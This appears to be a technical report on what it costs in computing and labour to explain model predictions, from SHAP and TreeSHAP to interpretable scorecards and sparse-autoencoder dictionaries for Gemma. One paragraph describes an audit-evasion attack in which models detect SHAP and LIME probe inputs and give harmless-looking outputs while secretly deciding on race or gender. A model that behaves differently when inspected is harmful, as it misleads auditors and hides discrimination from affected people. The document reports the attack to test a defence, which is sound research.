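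Good estimates can take far more than 500 runs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used just over 8,000 runs per text to get a reference for judging methods that need less computing. They tested two classifiers, one for restaurant and business reviews and one for toxic language. Each dataset had 4,000 texts and took 19 to 20 hours on an A100, a high-end AI chip, which is 17 to 18 seconds per text if they explained every text.

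Explaining the predictions of small models on tabular data takes so little computing time that few organisations would notice it. Rawal and colleagues timed SHAP on a neural network that predicts whether a person's income is high, and a laptop produced 36,177 explanations in 1,669 seconds, or less than a twentieth of a second each.

### Tree models

Many models for tabular data, including many credit models, are ensembles of decision trees. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for these models without going through every set of inputs separately. It sends all the sets down each tree together and tracks what share of them would go each way at every branch. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the running time as proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L is the number of leaves per tree and D is the depth. A hundred trees of depth 5, with 32 leaves each, come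 to 80,000 basic steps. A hundred trees of depth 10, with 1,024 leaves each, come to about 10 million.

Measured times vary just as widely. On small synthetic models, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports about a hundredth of a millisecond per prediction for TreeSHAP. On five text-classification ensembles with 24,000 to 181,000 leaves, some of them 100 levels deep, TreeSHAP took between 27 milliseconds and 1.7 seconds. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) compares two newer algorithms, both written in Python, on models that predict Californian house prices from eight inputs. The faster algorithm took 7 milliseconds per row on the small model and 41 seconds on the large one. The slower took 108 seconds on the large model, so even a polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow for a customer waiting at a screen.

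Some of the speed is also illusory. *QuadraSHAP* checks whether the scores add up as they should, and one of the algorithms it compares became so unstable on deeper trees that its running time was meaningless.

TreeSHAP users also have to choose between two definitions of the scores, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the results differ whenever inputs are correlated. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and people with high incomes usually own their homes. One definition replaces the unknown inputs independently of the known ones. Home ownership then scores zero, because changing it never changes the output. The other fills in the unknown inputs using patterns in the training data, so home ownership gets some credit because it helps to predict income. An applicant could reasonably ask which definition the lender used, and extra computing won't settle which one is right.

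### Gradient methods

A gradient measures how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly. For a neural network, a single backward pass through the layers gives the gradient for every input, so scoring a thousand inputs takes little more computation than scoring one. The user needs the model's weights, which companies that sell access to language models usually don't release. The method also fails on decision trees, whose output stays flat and then jumps as an input changes.

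A plain gradient can mislead when the output has levelled off. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradients over a series of steps, typically about 50, from a neutral starting point to the actual input.

*Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) reports how much computation these methods needed for a forecasting model on a graphics processor (GPU), expressed as a number of ordinary model runs. A plain gradient took the equivalent of about 2.5 runs and Integrated Gradients about 91. Occlusion, which hides one part of the input at a time and doesn't need the model's weights, took about 46 and was the most faithful of the post hoc methods. Integrated Gradients therefore took about twice as much computation as occlusion without being more faithful.

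The same work proposes a forecaster that produces an explanation as part of each forecast, with no extra computation. Its explanations scored higher on faithfulness than those from any of the post hoc methods. Two older forecasters with built-in explanations also needed no extra computation, but their faithfulness scores were negative.

A score that takes little compute may also carry little information about the individual. Rawal and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients and LIME on a benchmark model that predicts reoffending, and found that both gave the same scores when a person's age and length of stay in custody changed. Both methods measure something like the model's slope, which is nearly the same for everyone if the model is close to linear.

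None of the methods described so far measures how reliable its scores are. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) does this for a model that classifies faults in electricity supply, by repeating each explanation on 100 slightly different versions of the model. An explanation then takes about a hundred times as long, 12.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, or 1.3 seconds with ten versions. The method also requires the original training data and a fixed setup time of under two minutes on a GPU.

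### Training a model to explain

An amortised explainer is a second model that learns to predict what a slow explanation method would produce. Once trained, it explains each new case in a single pass. *FastSHAP* (2021) introduced a version for Shapley values that trains without exact values, and found it orders of magnitude faster than methods that compute each explanation from scratch. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) trains its explainer on noisy estimates that are quick to compute, relying on the errors to cancel out over many examples.

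Training an explainer moves most of the computing up front, so the break-even formula applies. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained an explainer for the model with 58 inputs on 2,000 examples, each explained by sampling twelve orders of the inputs. That takes 697 runs per example, or about 1.4 million runs before the explainer produces anything. Every later explanation saves 696 runs, so the explainer breaks even after about 2,000 of them. As a rough rule, an explainer has to replace about as many sampled explanations as it was trained on before it saves any computing.

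*Learn to Rank* (2026) measures how many of an image classifier's predictions an explainer must explain before it saves as much time as its training took. Training took about four and a half hours on four GPUs, and the break-even point was 1,190, 14,070 or 19,190 explanations, depending on which slower method the explainer replaced. Dividing the training time by these numbers gives a saving of nearly 14 seconds per image over the slowest method and less than one second over the fastest. A two-hour training run lowered the break-even range to between 530 and 8,530 explanations, with a small loss of quality.

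These figures count elapsed time. Counting GPU-hours instead could make the break-even points up to four times higher if a rival method needs only one GPU. The figures also apply to only one version of the classifier. An organisation that retrains its model every month and explains 1,000 images a month would never save enough time to offset the longer training run, compared with any of the three rival methods.

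Amortisation also reduces accuracy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a pizza review that a classifier had marked as negative. The reference method, which needs much more computation, picked out the words "not amazing". The faster amortised explainer missed them and highlighted "Better than" instead. Across all the reviews given to that classifier, the explainer's ranking of the words had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the reference ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

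### Rule of Thumb: one fit for a whole dataset

Rawal and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, propose a method that never runs the model again. It needs only a record of past inputs and outputs, so a lender that keeps decision logs already has the data. The method, called Rule of Thumb or RoT, looks for one function per input such that

model output ≈ F( G + the sum of f_j(x_j) over the inputs j that are known )

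G is the best guess for someone about whom nothing is known, and F either leaves the sum unchanged or converts it to a probability. The approximation has to be as accurate as possible for every subset of the inputs. The fitting program achieves this by hiding inputs at random during training, which takes hardly longer than an ordinary fit. The score of an input is f_j(x_j), the amount that learning its value should change one's guess on average. SHAP and LIME start from scratch for each decision, whereas RoT fits once and then looks up the scores.

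The largest test used a language model that predicts the outcome of appeals in Indian courts. Law students had marked the passages they thought decisive. Rawal and colleagues discarded cases with unusable annotations and cases where the model's prediction was wrong, which left 502. They fitted RoT on 401 of these and explained the other 101. They measured agreement with a score that is 1 if every marked passage ranks above every unmarked one, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random. They also calculated a second score, based on precision and recall.

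| Method | Agreement with annotators | Alternative score |
|---|---|---|
| RoT | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| SHAP (500 runs) | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LIME (5,000 runs) | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Random scores | 0.47 | 0.53 |

RoT and SHAP have similar scores, and are almost equal on the alternative score. LIME did worst of the four, despite using ten times as many runs as SHAP. Rawal and colleagues point out that the scores measure agreement with law students, and that closer agreement does not necessarily mean a better explanation. The students marked the passages that mattered to the court, but a model can predict the right outcome from quite different passages, and a faithful explanation would then score badly.

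On a laptop without GPU acceleration, a SHAP explanation took 1,320 seconds on average. The first RoT explanation took 1,160 seconds, but each further one took less than 0.1 milliseconds. Rawal and colleagues calculate from these timings that 13 million further RoT explanations could be produced in the time one SHAP explanation takes.

That ratio compares only the time each additional explanation takes. For all 101 cases in the experiment, SHAP needed about 37 hours and RoT about 19 minutes, so RoT was roughly 115 times faster overall. On average, RoT's total time breaks even with SHAP's at the first explanation, but SHAP was much quicker on some cases, and its seven fastest explanations together took as long as all 101 from RoT. On small tabular models, RoT was between 9 and 844 times faster than SHAP in total. At the lower end, 154 explanations took one second instead of ten, which gives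 little reason to change method.

RoT also had an advantage in the court experiment, because it used numerical representations of the text from inside the model it was explaining. A harder test used 1,600 film reviews that a commercial language model had classified through its public interface. RoT took its representations from an unrelated model and made no extra calls to the commercial model. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.72, compared with 0.50 for random scores.

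### What a single fit can say about one case

RoT's speed comes with a restriction. For tabular data, each score depends only on the value of that one input, so two applicants with a steady income get the same score for it even if their other inputs differ. In the toy model, the scores can be worked out by hand using the version of RoT that does not adjust the sum. With independent inputs, the score is the approval rate among people with that value minus the overall rate of 0.625.

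| Applicant | Method | Guarantor | Income | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor only (1,0,0) | Shapley | 0.458 | −0.042 | −0.042 |
| | RoT | 0.375 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Income and record only (0,1,1) | Shapley | −0.208 | 0.292 | 0.292 |
| | RoT | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| All three (1,1,1) | Shapley | 0.208 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| | RoT | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Income was essential for applicant (0,1,1) but made no difference for (1,1,1), who had a guarantor. The Shapley values for income, 0.292 and 0.083, reflect this. RoT gives income 0.125 in both cases. For (0,1,1), RoT's scores and the starting guess add up to 0.5, which does not indicate either outcome, although the lender's rule approves this applicant. No additive method can represent that income and record count only in combination.

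In this example, an input's RoT score is the shift it causes when the guesser learns it first. Its Shapley value averages that shift with the shifts it causes in all the later positions. The two scores therefore measure different things, and they can disagree even about direction. Rawal and colleagues describe a 30-year-old patient for whom a model predicts a 23.5% probability of diabetes. Both methods rank glucose as the most important input, but the patient's age lowers the predicted risk according to RoT and raises it according to SHAP.

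RoT can even score facts that the model never received. Rawal and colleagues did this with candidates' race, gender and political orientation in a test of CV screening, and found negligible scores. This helps an auditor looking for patterns, but it also means that a high RoT score doesn't prove the model used the fact, because an unused fact would score highly if it correlated with one the model did use.

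In return, RoT resists one kind of deception. SHAP and LIME feed the model artificial cases, so a dishonest owner can build a model that detects them and produces harmless-looking outputs. Rawal and colleagues recreated this attack with models that secretly based their decisions on race or gender. In nine of ten experiments, SHAP and LIME ranked the hidden input as the most important in no more than 5% of cases. RoT, which uses only real decisions, ranked it first in more than 89% of cases in every experiment.

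For tabular data, a RoT fit in effect produces a points table, much like a published credit score, except that the table only approximates the model. Every local explanation is read from that table, so each additional one takes almost no computation. The restriction is looser for text, because a word's numerical representation already reflects the words around it, so the same word can score differently in two sentences.

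Rawal and colleagues expect the time savings to reduce environmental impact too, but they did not measure energy use. *The Cost of Understanding* (Jean-Quartier, Bein and colleagues, 2023) compares eleven tools for measuring it. Some read the power counters built into a processor, while others only time the program or count its arithmetic operations, so energy figures from different studies are hard to compare. Until better figures are available, the number of model runs is probably the most practical guide to the energy an explanation uses on given hardware.

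### Spending more on the difficult cases

An organisation can also combine methods that need little computation with methods that need more. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proposed a scheme in 2024 in which an amortised explainer handles most cases, and a sampling method helps with those where the amortised explanation is likely to be poor. To find these cases, they either trained twenty copies of the explainer and looked at where the copies disagreed, or trained another model to predict the explainer's error.

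The table gives the average squared error of the low-compute explanations, measured against the high-compute reference. The datasets have different scales, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

| Dataset | All cases | The half judged most reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income | 0.014 | below 0.003 |
| News sharing | 0.032 | below 0.025 |
| Reviews | 0.11 | below 0.07 |
| Toxic language | 0.032 | below 0.007 |

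The selection works well for personal income and toxic language, but only modestly for news. For personal income, the figures imply that the less reliable half has an average error of about 0.025, eight times that of the reliable half, so the less reliable cases are the ones worth spending money on.

For these cases, the scheme takes a weighted average of the low-compute explanation and a sampled one, with weights chosen in advance to minimise the error. The average is often more accurate than the sampled explanation alone, since even a poor guess contains some information. On the reviews, giving 20% of the cases a sampled explanation raised the correlation with the reference from 0.2 to just over 0.3, a large relative gain that still leaves the explanations weak.

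A designer can work backwards from a budget. If a sampled explanation takes k runs and a share α of cases gets only the cheap one, then

average runs per explanation = 1 + (1 − α) × k

If a model has 20 inputs and the sampling method uses 12 orders, k is 241. With an average budget of 50 runs per explanation, α is about 0.8, so the sampling method can be used for about one case in five.

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use a simpler signal, the model's uncertainty due to having too few similar cases in its training data. For a random forest, a common type of tree ensemble, they measure this by how much the trees disagree, which takes no extra computation beyond the prediction. For a neural network, they estimate it from 50 runs, 1% of the number LIME needs. One use of the signal is to skip explaining the most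 uncertain cases. Skipping half of all cases this way reduces LIME's computation to 51% of the original amount.

Stability here means how little the ranking of the scores changed when noise was added to the inputs, with 1 meaning no change. For a random forest explained by TreeSHAP, skipping the more uncertain half of the predictions raised average stability from 0.821 to 0.937 on a dataset of dry beans and from 0.879 to 0.965 on one of rice grains. The gain on a wine dataset was small, from 0.740 to 0.777. With a neural network and LIME, stability on the wine data fell slightly, from 0.747 to 0.725.

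Averages improve here partly because the hard cases are excluded. A lender that must give every refused applicant a reason can't exclude anyone, and the applicants about whom the model is unsure may have the best grounds for complaint. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore also suggest sending uncertain cases to a more thorough method. Their own results give some reason to doubt that this would help much. Because TreeSHAP is exact, the instability they found with it comes from the model rather than from too little sampling, and more computing on the explanation won't remove it.

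The rule for choosing which predictions to explain matters as much as the explanation method. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) sets out five such policies for a system that detects attacks on internet-connected devices, ranging from explaining every prediction to explaining only those with an attack probability between 40% and 60%. One policy, which aims to cover about 95% of the attacks that the detector misses, has to explain every case with an attack probability above roughly 0.5% to 1%, depending on the model. An analyst who looked only at cases between 40% and 60% would not see a missed attack that the detector had given a probability of 2%.

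Another way to explain a prediction with little computation is to ask a language model to explain its own answer. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tests this on the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Self-explanations took the least computation but were the least effective, while post hoc methods that altered the input many times were the most effective but took the most computation. Hybrids were nearly as effective as the post hoc methods and used a fraction of the computation. This matches Monteiro Paes and colleagues' finding that a guess made with little computation is worth keeping as a starting point.

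### From many local scores to a global summary

People often build a global explanation from local ones by computing scores for many cases and averaging them. The average has to ignore the scores' signs. Across the eight toy applicants, each input's signed Shapley values sum to zero, because the input helps some applicants as much in total as it hurts others. Without the signs, the averages are 0.375 for the guarantor and 0.125 each for income and record. Counting how many decisions each input can switch (six, two and two) gives the same 3:1:1 ratio.

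The total computing time is the time each additional explanation takes multiplied by the number of cases. For the 36,177 people in the laptop test, running SHAP on the neural network comes to about 28 minutes. A random sample of a thousand people would have taken under a minute and probably given much the same ranking. For the court model, even 101 cases took 37 hours. A lender that explains each refusal already has local scores for those cases, but a summary based on them would describe only the people it refused.

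Any fault in the local scores carries over to their average. Rawal and colleagues repeated a journalistic investigation of how Amazon ranks products in its search results. Outsiders can't run Amazon's system, so the journalists had trained a model to imitate it and explained the imitation with SHAP. Rawal and colleagues trained several imitations with nearly equal accuracy, between 69% and 72%, and summed the SHAP scores over 283 product comparisons. Being an Amazon brand was the most important factor in every imitation, but the order of the other factors varied. RoT, which needed no imitation, also ranked Amazon's brands first, and it showed that being sold by Amazon mattered too, which the SHAP summaries had not shown. The computing took under a second with RoT and about five minutes with SHAP, but that difference is trivial for an audit, and the choice of imitation was a bigger problem.

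For some models, a global summary can be computed directly. *qshap* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide a tree model's R², the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions account for, among the inputs. In one common design, every branch at the same level of a tree applies the same test, and all cases that end in the same leaf can share a calculation, so the number of calculations per tree stops growing once there are more cases than leaves. In the tests, the calculation took less time than training the model. These scores show how much each input contributed to the model's accuracy, whereas averaged local scores show how much it moved the outputs. An input that pushes predictions strongly in the wrong direction would have a high averaged local score but a low share of R².

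## What it costs to use a model that is interpretable throughout

An interpretable model is its own global explanation. As with the SCHUFA score, anyone can also get local explanations from it by adding up points or following a path through a tree. However, it may be less accurate than an opaque model, and researchers disagree about how much. In comparisons from 2025 and 2026, the best interpretable models came close to older opaque ones on many yes-or-no predictions, did worse when predicting amounts, and fell well behind the newest neural networks for data in tables.

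### A scorecard and one applicant

The toy lender's rule, guarantor OR (income AND record), can be written as a scorecard with a pass mark of 2:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Guarantor | 2 |
| Steady income | 1 |
| Clean payment record | 1 |

An applicant with only a clean record scores 1, one point short of the pass mark. A steady income would have added one point and a guarantor two. The lender can work out this local explanation with simple arithmetic, without running the model again. The explanation is exactly faithful because the model makes its decision by adding up these points.

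### The dispute over accuracy

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and their co-authors warned in 2017 that a demand for explanation could lead a system to reject a better solution because nobody can reduce it to factors people understand. Even without that technical limit, the person in charge can discard the better solution for one that is easier to defend in court. When the unexplained version makes fewer errors overall, Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest it may be enough to monitor those errors and check that they don't fall on protected groups.

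The money-laundering example from Beaudouin and colleagues suggests why small gains in detection could matter. If authorities seize less than 1% of criminal transfers, raising that share by one percentage point would more than double the amount seized. The paper cites a 2018 report by the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, which lists explainability as one reason banks don't introduce better AI detectors. But the example doesn't compare a readable detector with an opaque one, so we can't tell from it how much accuracy the banks were giving up. Better detection also might not lead to more seizures, since investigators still have to act on the alerts.

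The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues take the opposite view. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that most algorithms are about equally accurate on tabular data, and that interpretable models do not generally lose accuracy even when the dataset and measure of success are fixed. It also argues that, in practice, combining messy data with a complicated black box leads to worse decisions. Benchmarks can't test that last claim because all entrants use the same finished data.

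Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on twenty tabular datasets. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off", which is a weaker claim than that interpretability never reduces performance.

### Additive models against boosted trees

An additive model extends a scorecard by replacing the fixed points for each input with a curve, so that income, for example, can add more to the score at some levels than at others. The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, which also includes surfaces for selected pairs of inputs. The usual alternatives are boosted trees, large ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost are popular programs for building them.

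*Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Cheon, Joo and Lee, 2026) compares an EBM with LightGBM and with the researchers' own new method. On 32 yes-or-no tasks, the EBM had a mean AUC of 0.895 and LightGBM 0.894. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The EBM used its default settings, whereas the researchers tuned LightGBM for each task.

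The EBM did worse on 35 tasks that involved predicting an amount, with an average rank of 2.71 among the three methods, against 1.49 for LightGBM. For house prices around Seattle, its typical error was $105,300, about 5% more than LightGBM's $100,600.

The toy lender suggests one possible reason for the contrast. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the best additive fit gives an applicant with only an income and a clean record 0.5, just as Rule of Thumb did. That would be a large error if the task were to predict an amount. But every approved applicant gets at least 0.5 and every refused one at most 0.25, so a cut-off between 0.25 and 0.5 gets all eight decisions right.

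Cheon and colleagues' method splits its predictions exactly into curves for single inputs, surfaces for pairs, and a remainder that depends on three or more inputs together. Only the curves and surfaces are easy to plot. Dropping the remainder to make the model readable raised the error by a median of 4.1% across the 35 tasks, but on four of them the error became between 3.5 and 21 times as large. A designer therefore can't rely on the average increase in error from other people's datasets.

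### The wider field

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public benchmark for tabular models. It examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, after removing duplicates, artificial tasks and poor-quality data, among others. It rates models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. The first two columns of figures below come from the November 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026). All models except the first were tuned. The last column converts the ratings into each model's chance of beating the EBM on a dataset.

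| Model | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was, on average | Chance of beating the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,957 | 4% | 99% |
| CatBoost | 1,389 | 17% | 72% |
| XGBoost | 1,336 | 18% | 66% |
| EBM | 1,220 | 21% | – |
| Linear model | 949 | 35% | 17% |

Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so a model that always wins by a tiny margin gets a very high rating. The error column, which uses a definition from *TabPFN-3* (2026), better shows how much error interpretability adds. If we treat the averages as if they came from a single dataset, the EBM's error was about 4% higher than XGBoost's and about 21% higher than Kumo-Tabular's.

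Rudin's position therefore holds up fairly well against boosted trees and less well against tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables that can predict from a new table without tuning. In 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that foundation models were strongest on smaller datasets, while boosted trees were still strong contenders overall. By November 2026, foundation models held the top places on the whole leaderboard. Researchers are also trying to make neural networks for tables more readable. One of these, *XNNTab* (2025), matched XGBoost on two datasets and did slightly worse on another.

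Organisations can measure the loss on their own data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving gradually to more complex ones, and recording the gain from each step. This takes modest computing. By Cheon and colleagues' totals, tuning and fitting a model for an amount-prediction task took about 12 minutes on one processor thread for an EBM and about 3 minutes for LightGBM.

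A small loss of accuracy can still matter when a model makes many decisions. If the interpretable model gets an extra 0.5% of decisions wrong, a lender with 60,000 applicants per model version makes 300 more wrong decisions with each version.

### Searching for a small tree

Accuracy scores don't measure the work of finding a readable model. A program usually builds a decision tree greedily, picking the best first test and then the best next test on each branch, without revising earlier choices. With twenty yes-or-no inputs and three tests on every path, it compares 20 + 38 + 72 = 130 candidate tests. There are about 758 million possible trees of that shape, and the greedy program may miss a better one because the first test that is best on its own may not belong to the best tree.

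An optimal search finds the decision tree with the best balance of accuracy and size, using mathematical bounds to rule out most candidates without trying them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, including an optimal search program called GOSDT. GOSDT took about a hundred times as long as the greedy method. Its trees were much smaller, which made the explanations shorter, but very slightly less accurate.

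A hundred times a fraction of a second is still not long if the model is trained only once. The delay becomes a nuisance when the dataset is large or the model needs frequent retraining. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes a compromise that searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily closer to the leaves, where greedy choices do less harm.

Billa and colleagues did not include boosted trees, so their results can't settle the dispute over accuracy, but they do help in choosing among readable models. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting amounts. The EBM had a slight advantage on yes-or-no predictions, but the results of most other methods overlapped so much that the researchers advise trying several.

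### Preparing the inputs

A scorecard is only as readable as its inputs. Before the toy lender can give a point for a "clean payment record", someone has to decide how late a payment must be to count against an applicant, and for how many years it counts. GOSDT also needs yes-or-no inputs, so someone has to choose cut-offs for income or age, and each extra cut-off enlarges the search.

This work can take a lot of experts' time, which none of these benchmarks measured because they all start from finished tables. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe medical systems that take in tens of thousands of variables on diagnoses, drugs and procedures, whereas a doctor would think in terms such as "sepsis" or "hypertension". A program can learn to translate the variables into those terms, but it generally needs a large set of correctly labeled examples.

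### When a readable model gets too big

Billa and colleagues limited their trees to six tests per path, since deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. They chose this limit by judgement and did not test it on readers. A tree with six tests per path has at most 64 leaves, and one with ten has up to 1,024.

The size of a decision tree affects its global explanation more than its local ones. Each extra level can double the number of leaves that someone reading the whole tree has to understand, but adds only one test to an applicant's path. A tree that is far too large to serve as a global explanation can still explain each applicant's decision in ten steps, although some of those steps may not have affected the outcome.

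Additive models don't have this advantage, because every curve and surface contributes to every prediction. By default, the standard EBM software includes up to five pairs of inputs per input, and each pair adds a surface. A model with twenty inputs can therefore have 20 curves and 100 surfaces, which gives an auditor 120 plots to study and makes an applicant's score the sum of 120 numbers. A lender can give the applicant just the largest few numbers, but then the applicant doesn't have the whole calculation.

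Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that such models are readable only in name, because their curves have irregular bumps that nobody can check against knowledge of the field. Koike's alternative uses fifteen surfaces, each a single smooth hill or valley. On a diabetes dataset, it was almost as accurate as an EBM with pairs, with an AUC of 0.824 against 0.831. On a bicycle-hire dataset, its error was a third higher than that of an EBM with pairs, but a third lower than that of an EBM without them. Choosing the right pairs mattered more there than being free to draw complicated curves.

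### Images, free text and language models

All these comparisons use tables whose columns mean something to a person. A 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and none has a fixed meaning, since a dog can appear in any corner. A points table with a row for each pixel would be long and useless. Free text has a similar problem. A scorecard could give a restaurant review points for the word "amazing", but it would then have to handle "not amazing". *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly argues that because each test in a decision tree uses a single input, even large ensembles of trees can't outperform neural networks when the dataset is very large and the inputs are poorly defined.

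Rudin and colleagues think the case for interpretable models extends to images, and point out that such models can solve even the hardest computer vision benchmarks. But "interpretable" has a looser meaning there, because the models are neural networks. People can inspect some of the steps but can't read the whole model as they would a scorecard.

A scorecard can be used with images or text if a neural network first turns them into a few named inputs. A hospital could use a network to read clinical notes for signs of sepsis, then add up points on a scorecard that doctors can inspect. The scorecard would show how much the sepsis finding counted, but a doctor who doubted the finding would need a post hoc explanation of the network.

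Even this is possible only if the task's output is a score or a category. A scorecard cannot draft a letter or answer an open question, so the owner of a language model that does such work has no interpretable substitute to compare it with. The owner has to obtain both global and local explanations after the fact.

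## What explaining large language models has taken in computing and labour

Unlike a scorecard, a large language model can't be read directly, so a global explanation has to start by working out what the model's internal parts represent. The largest open release of tools for doing this required storing about 110 petabytes of data. Explaining one output takes far less computing, but the most detailed method relies on the same kind of tools and has taken experts hours per prompt. SHAP and LIME can score the words of a prompt without these tools, but they don't show what the model did with those words.

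### How a sparse autoencoder splits up a model's activity

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that holds information the model has computed from the text so far. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains that these numbers are hard to interpret because neurons, the basic units of the network, respond to many unrelated concepts rather than to one each, as researchers had hoped.

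The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second, very shallow network that splits each activation into a few learned features from a long list, which researchers often call a dictionary. They don't tell the autoencoder which features to look for. The method assumes that a model can detect millions of concepts but uses only a few at a time. When a model writes about omelettes, for example, it will probably use its concept of eggs and not its concept of relativity.

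The autoencoder works in two steps. An encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a strength and sets all strengths below a threshold to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from the features that are left. Each feature has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation, and the decoder adds them up:

rebuilt activation = sum of (strength × direction) over the active features + a constant

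Training adjusts both steps to make this penalty as small as possible:

penalty = squared difference between original and rebuilt activation + λ × number of active features

The researchers choose λ. A higher value gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary contains an "across" feature (1, 0), an "up" feature (0, 1) and a "slanted" feature (0.6, 0.8). "Across" and "up" together rebuild the activation exactly, with strengths 3 and 4. "Slanted" does so alone, with strength 5. If λ is 1, the penalty is 2 for the pair and 1 for "slanted", so training pushes towards using "slanted". If the activation is (3, 4.5), "slanted" alone leaves a squared error of 0.09, but the error and penalty total 1.09, which is still well below the pair's 2. Training therefore allows small errors to keep fewer features active, and these errors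 carry over into any explanation that uses the dictionary.

### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes training autoencoders to build dictionaries of features for Gemma 2, Google's family of open language models. The team trained them at three places in every layer of the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and in a few layers of the 27-billion model. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million learned features in total, many of which probably overlap. There are more than 2,000 autoencoders counting the versions with different numbers of active features.

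A single dictionary is fairly quick to train. For one with about 131,000 features, eight of Google's older AI chips took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens. At that speed, the full training text of 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours. The total computing time is large because the training is repeated for each place, layer and setting.

Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much computing as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Google DeepMind puts the total at about 15% of the computing used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, not counting one part of that model's training. The second figure is more useful to a designer because it compares the computing used for the explanation with that used to train the model being explained. But the total also includes work on other models, and a less thorough set of dictionaries would have taken much less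 computing.

Storage was the project's other large requirement, at about 20 pebibytes in total. Saving the activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model takes about 100 tebibytes, or roughly 14 kilobytes per token. The team could have rerun Gemma each time instead, but it calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as generating them again. Researchers usually reuse the stored activations to train several dictionaries while they look for good settings. If they knew the settings in advance, they could train all the dictionaries at once without storing the activations.

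The second release, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covered the newer Gemma 3 family and was several times larger.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2024 | December 2025 |
| Full coverage of layers | Models with 2 and 9 billion parameters | Models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters |
| Stored data | About 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) | About 110 petabytes |
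| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | Over 1 trillion |

These fixed costs recur with each new model family, but not necessarily with a lightly retrained version of the same model. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by training the dictionaries for the basic versions a little further on conversations. They did this because earlier work had found that most features carry over. A company that updates its chatbot every month could probably do the same, although the saving will shrink as the model moves further from the original.

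Organisations that use an open model can also share the cost. Anyone can download the Gemma Scope dictionaries for free, so a university that studies Gemma 3 doesn't have to pay to train them. The owner of a closed model has to pay to train its own dictionaries.

### Labelling features by machine

The features in a new dictionary have no labels. Each is defined by a direction and a threshold, and somebody has to work out what it responds to. Few organisations could pay people to do that for 30 million features, so researchers use another language model.

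EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described the procedure in July 2024. A program collects passages in which the feature is active and marks the tokens that activate it. For one feature, it marked "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The labelling model reads the passages and writes a short description, which here would be something like "idioms".

A second step checks the label, and its price depends heavily on the method. In the older method, simulation, a model uses the label to predict how active the feature will be on every token of a text, and a program compares the predictions with the real activity. EleutherAI tried two cheaper checks. In detection, the model receives a few passages and picks out those in which the feature should be active. In fuzzing, it receives passages with marked tokens and predicts whether the feature is active on those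 tokens.

The table gives EleutherAI's estimates for a million features, at the prices of July 2024.

| Step | With GPT-4o mini | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the labels | $160 | $3,400 |
| Checking by detection or fuzzing | $125 | $2,540 |
| Checking by simulation | $4,700 | $96,000 |

EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. Its own procedure would cost $1,300 with an open model, Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The cost per feature falls from about 13 cents to between 0.1 and 0.6 cents. Most of the saving seems to come from how the labels are checked, since checking a label by simulation costs nearly thirty times as much as writing it.

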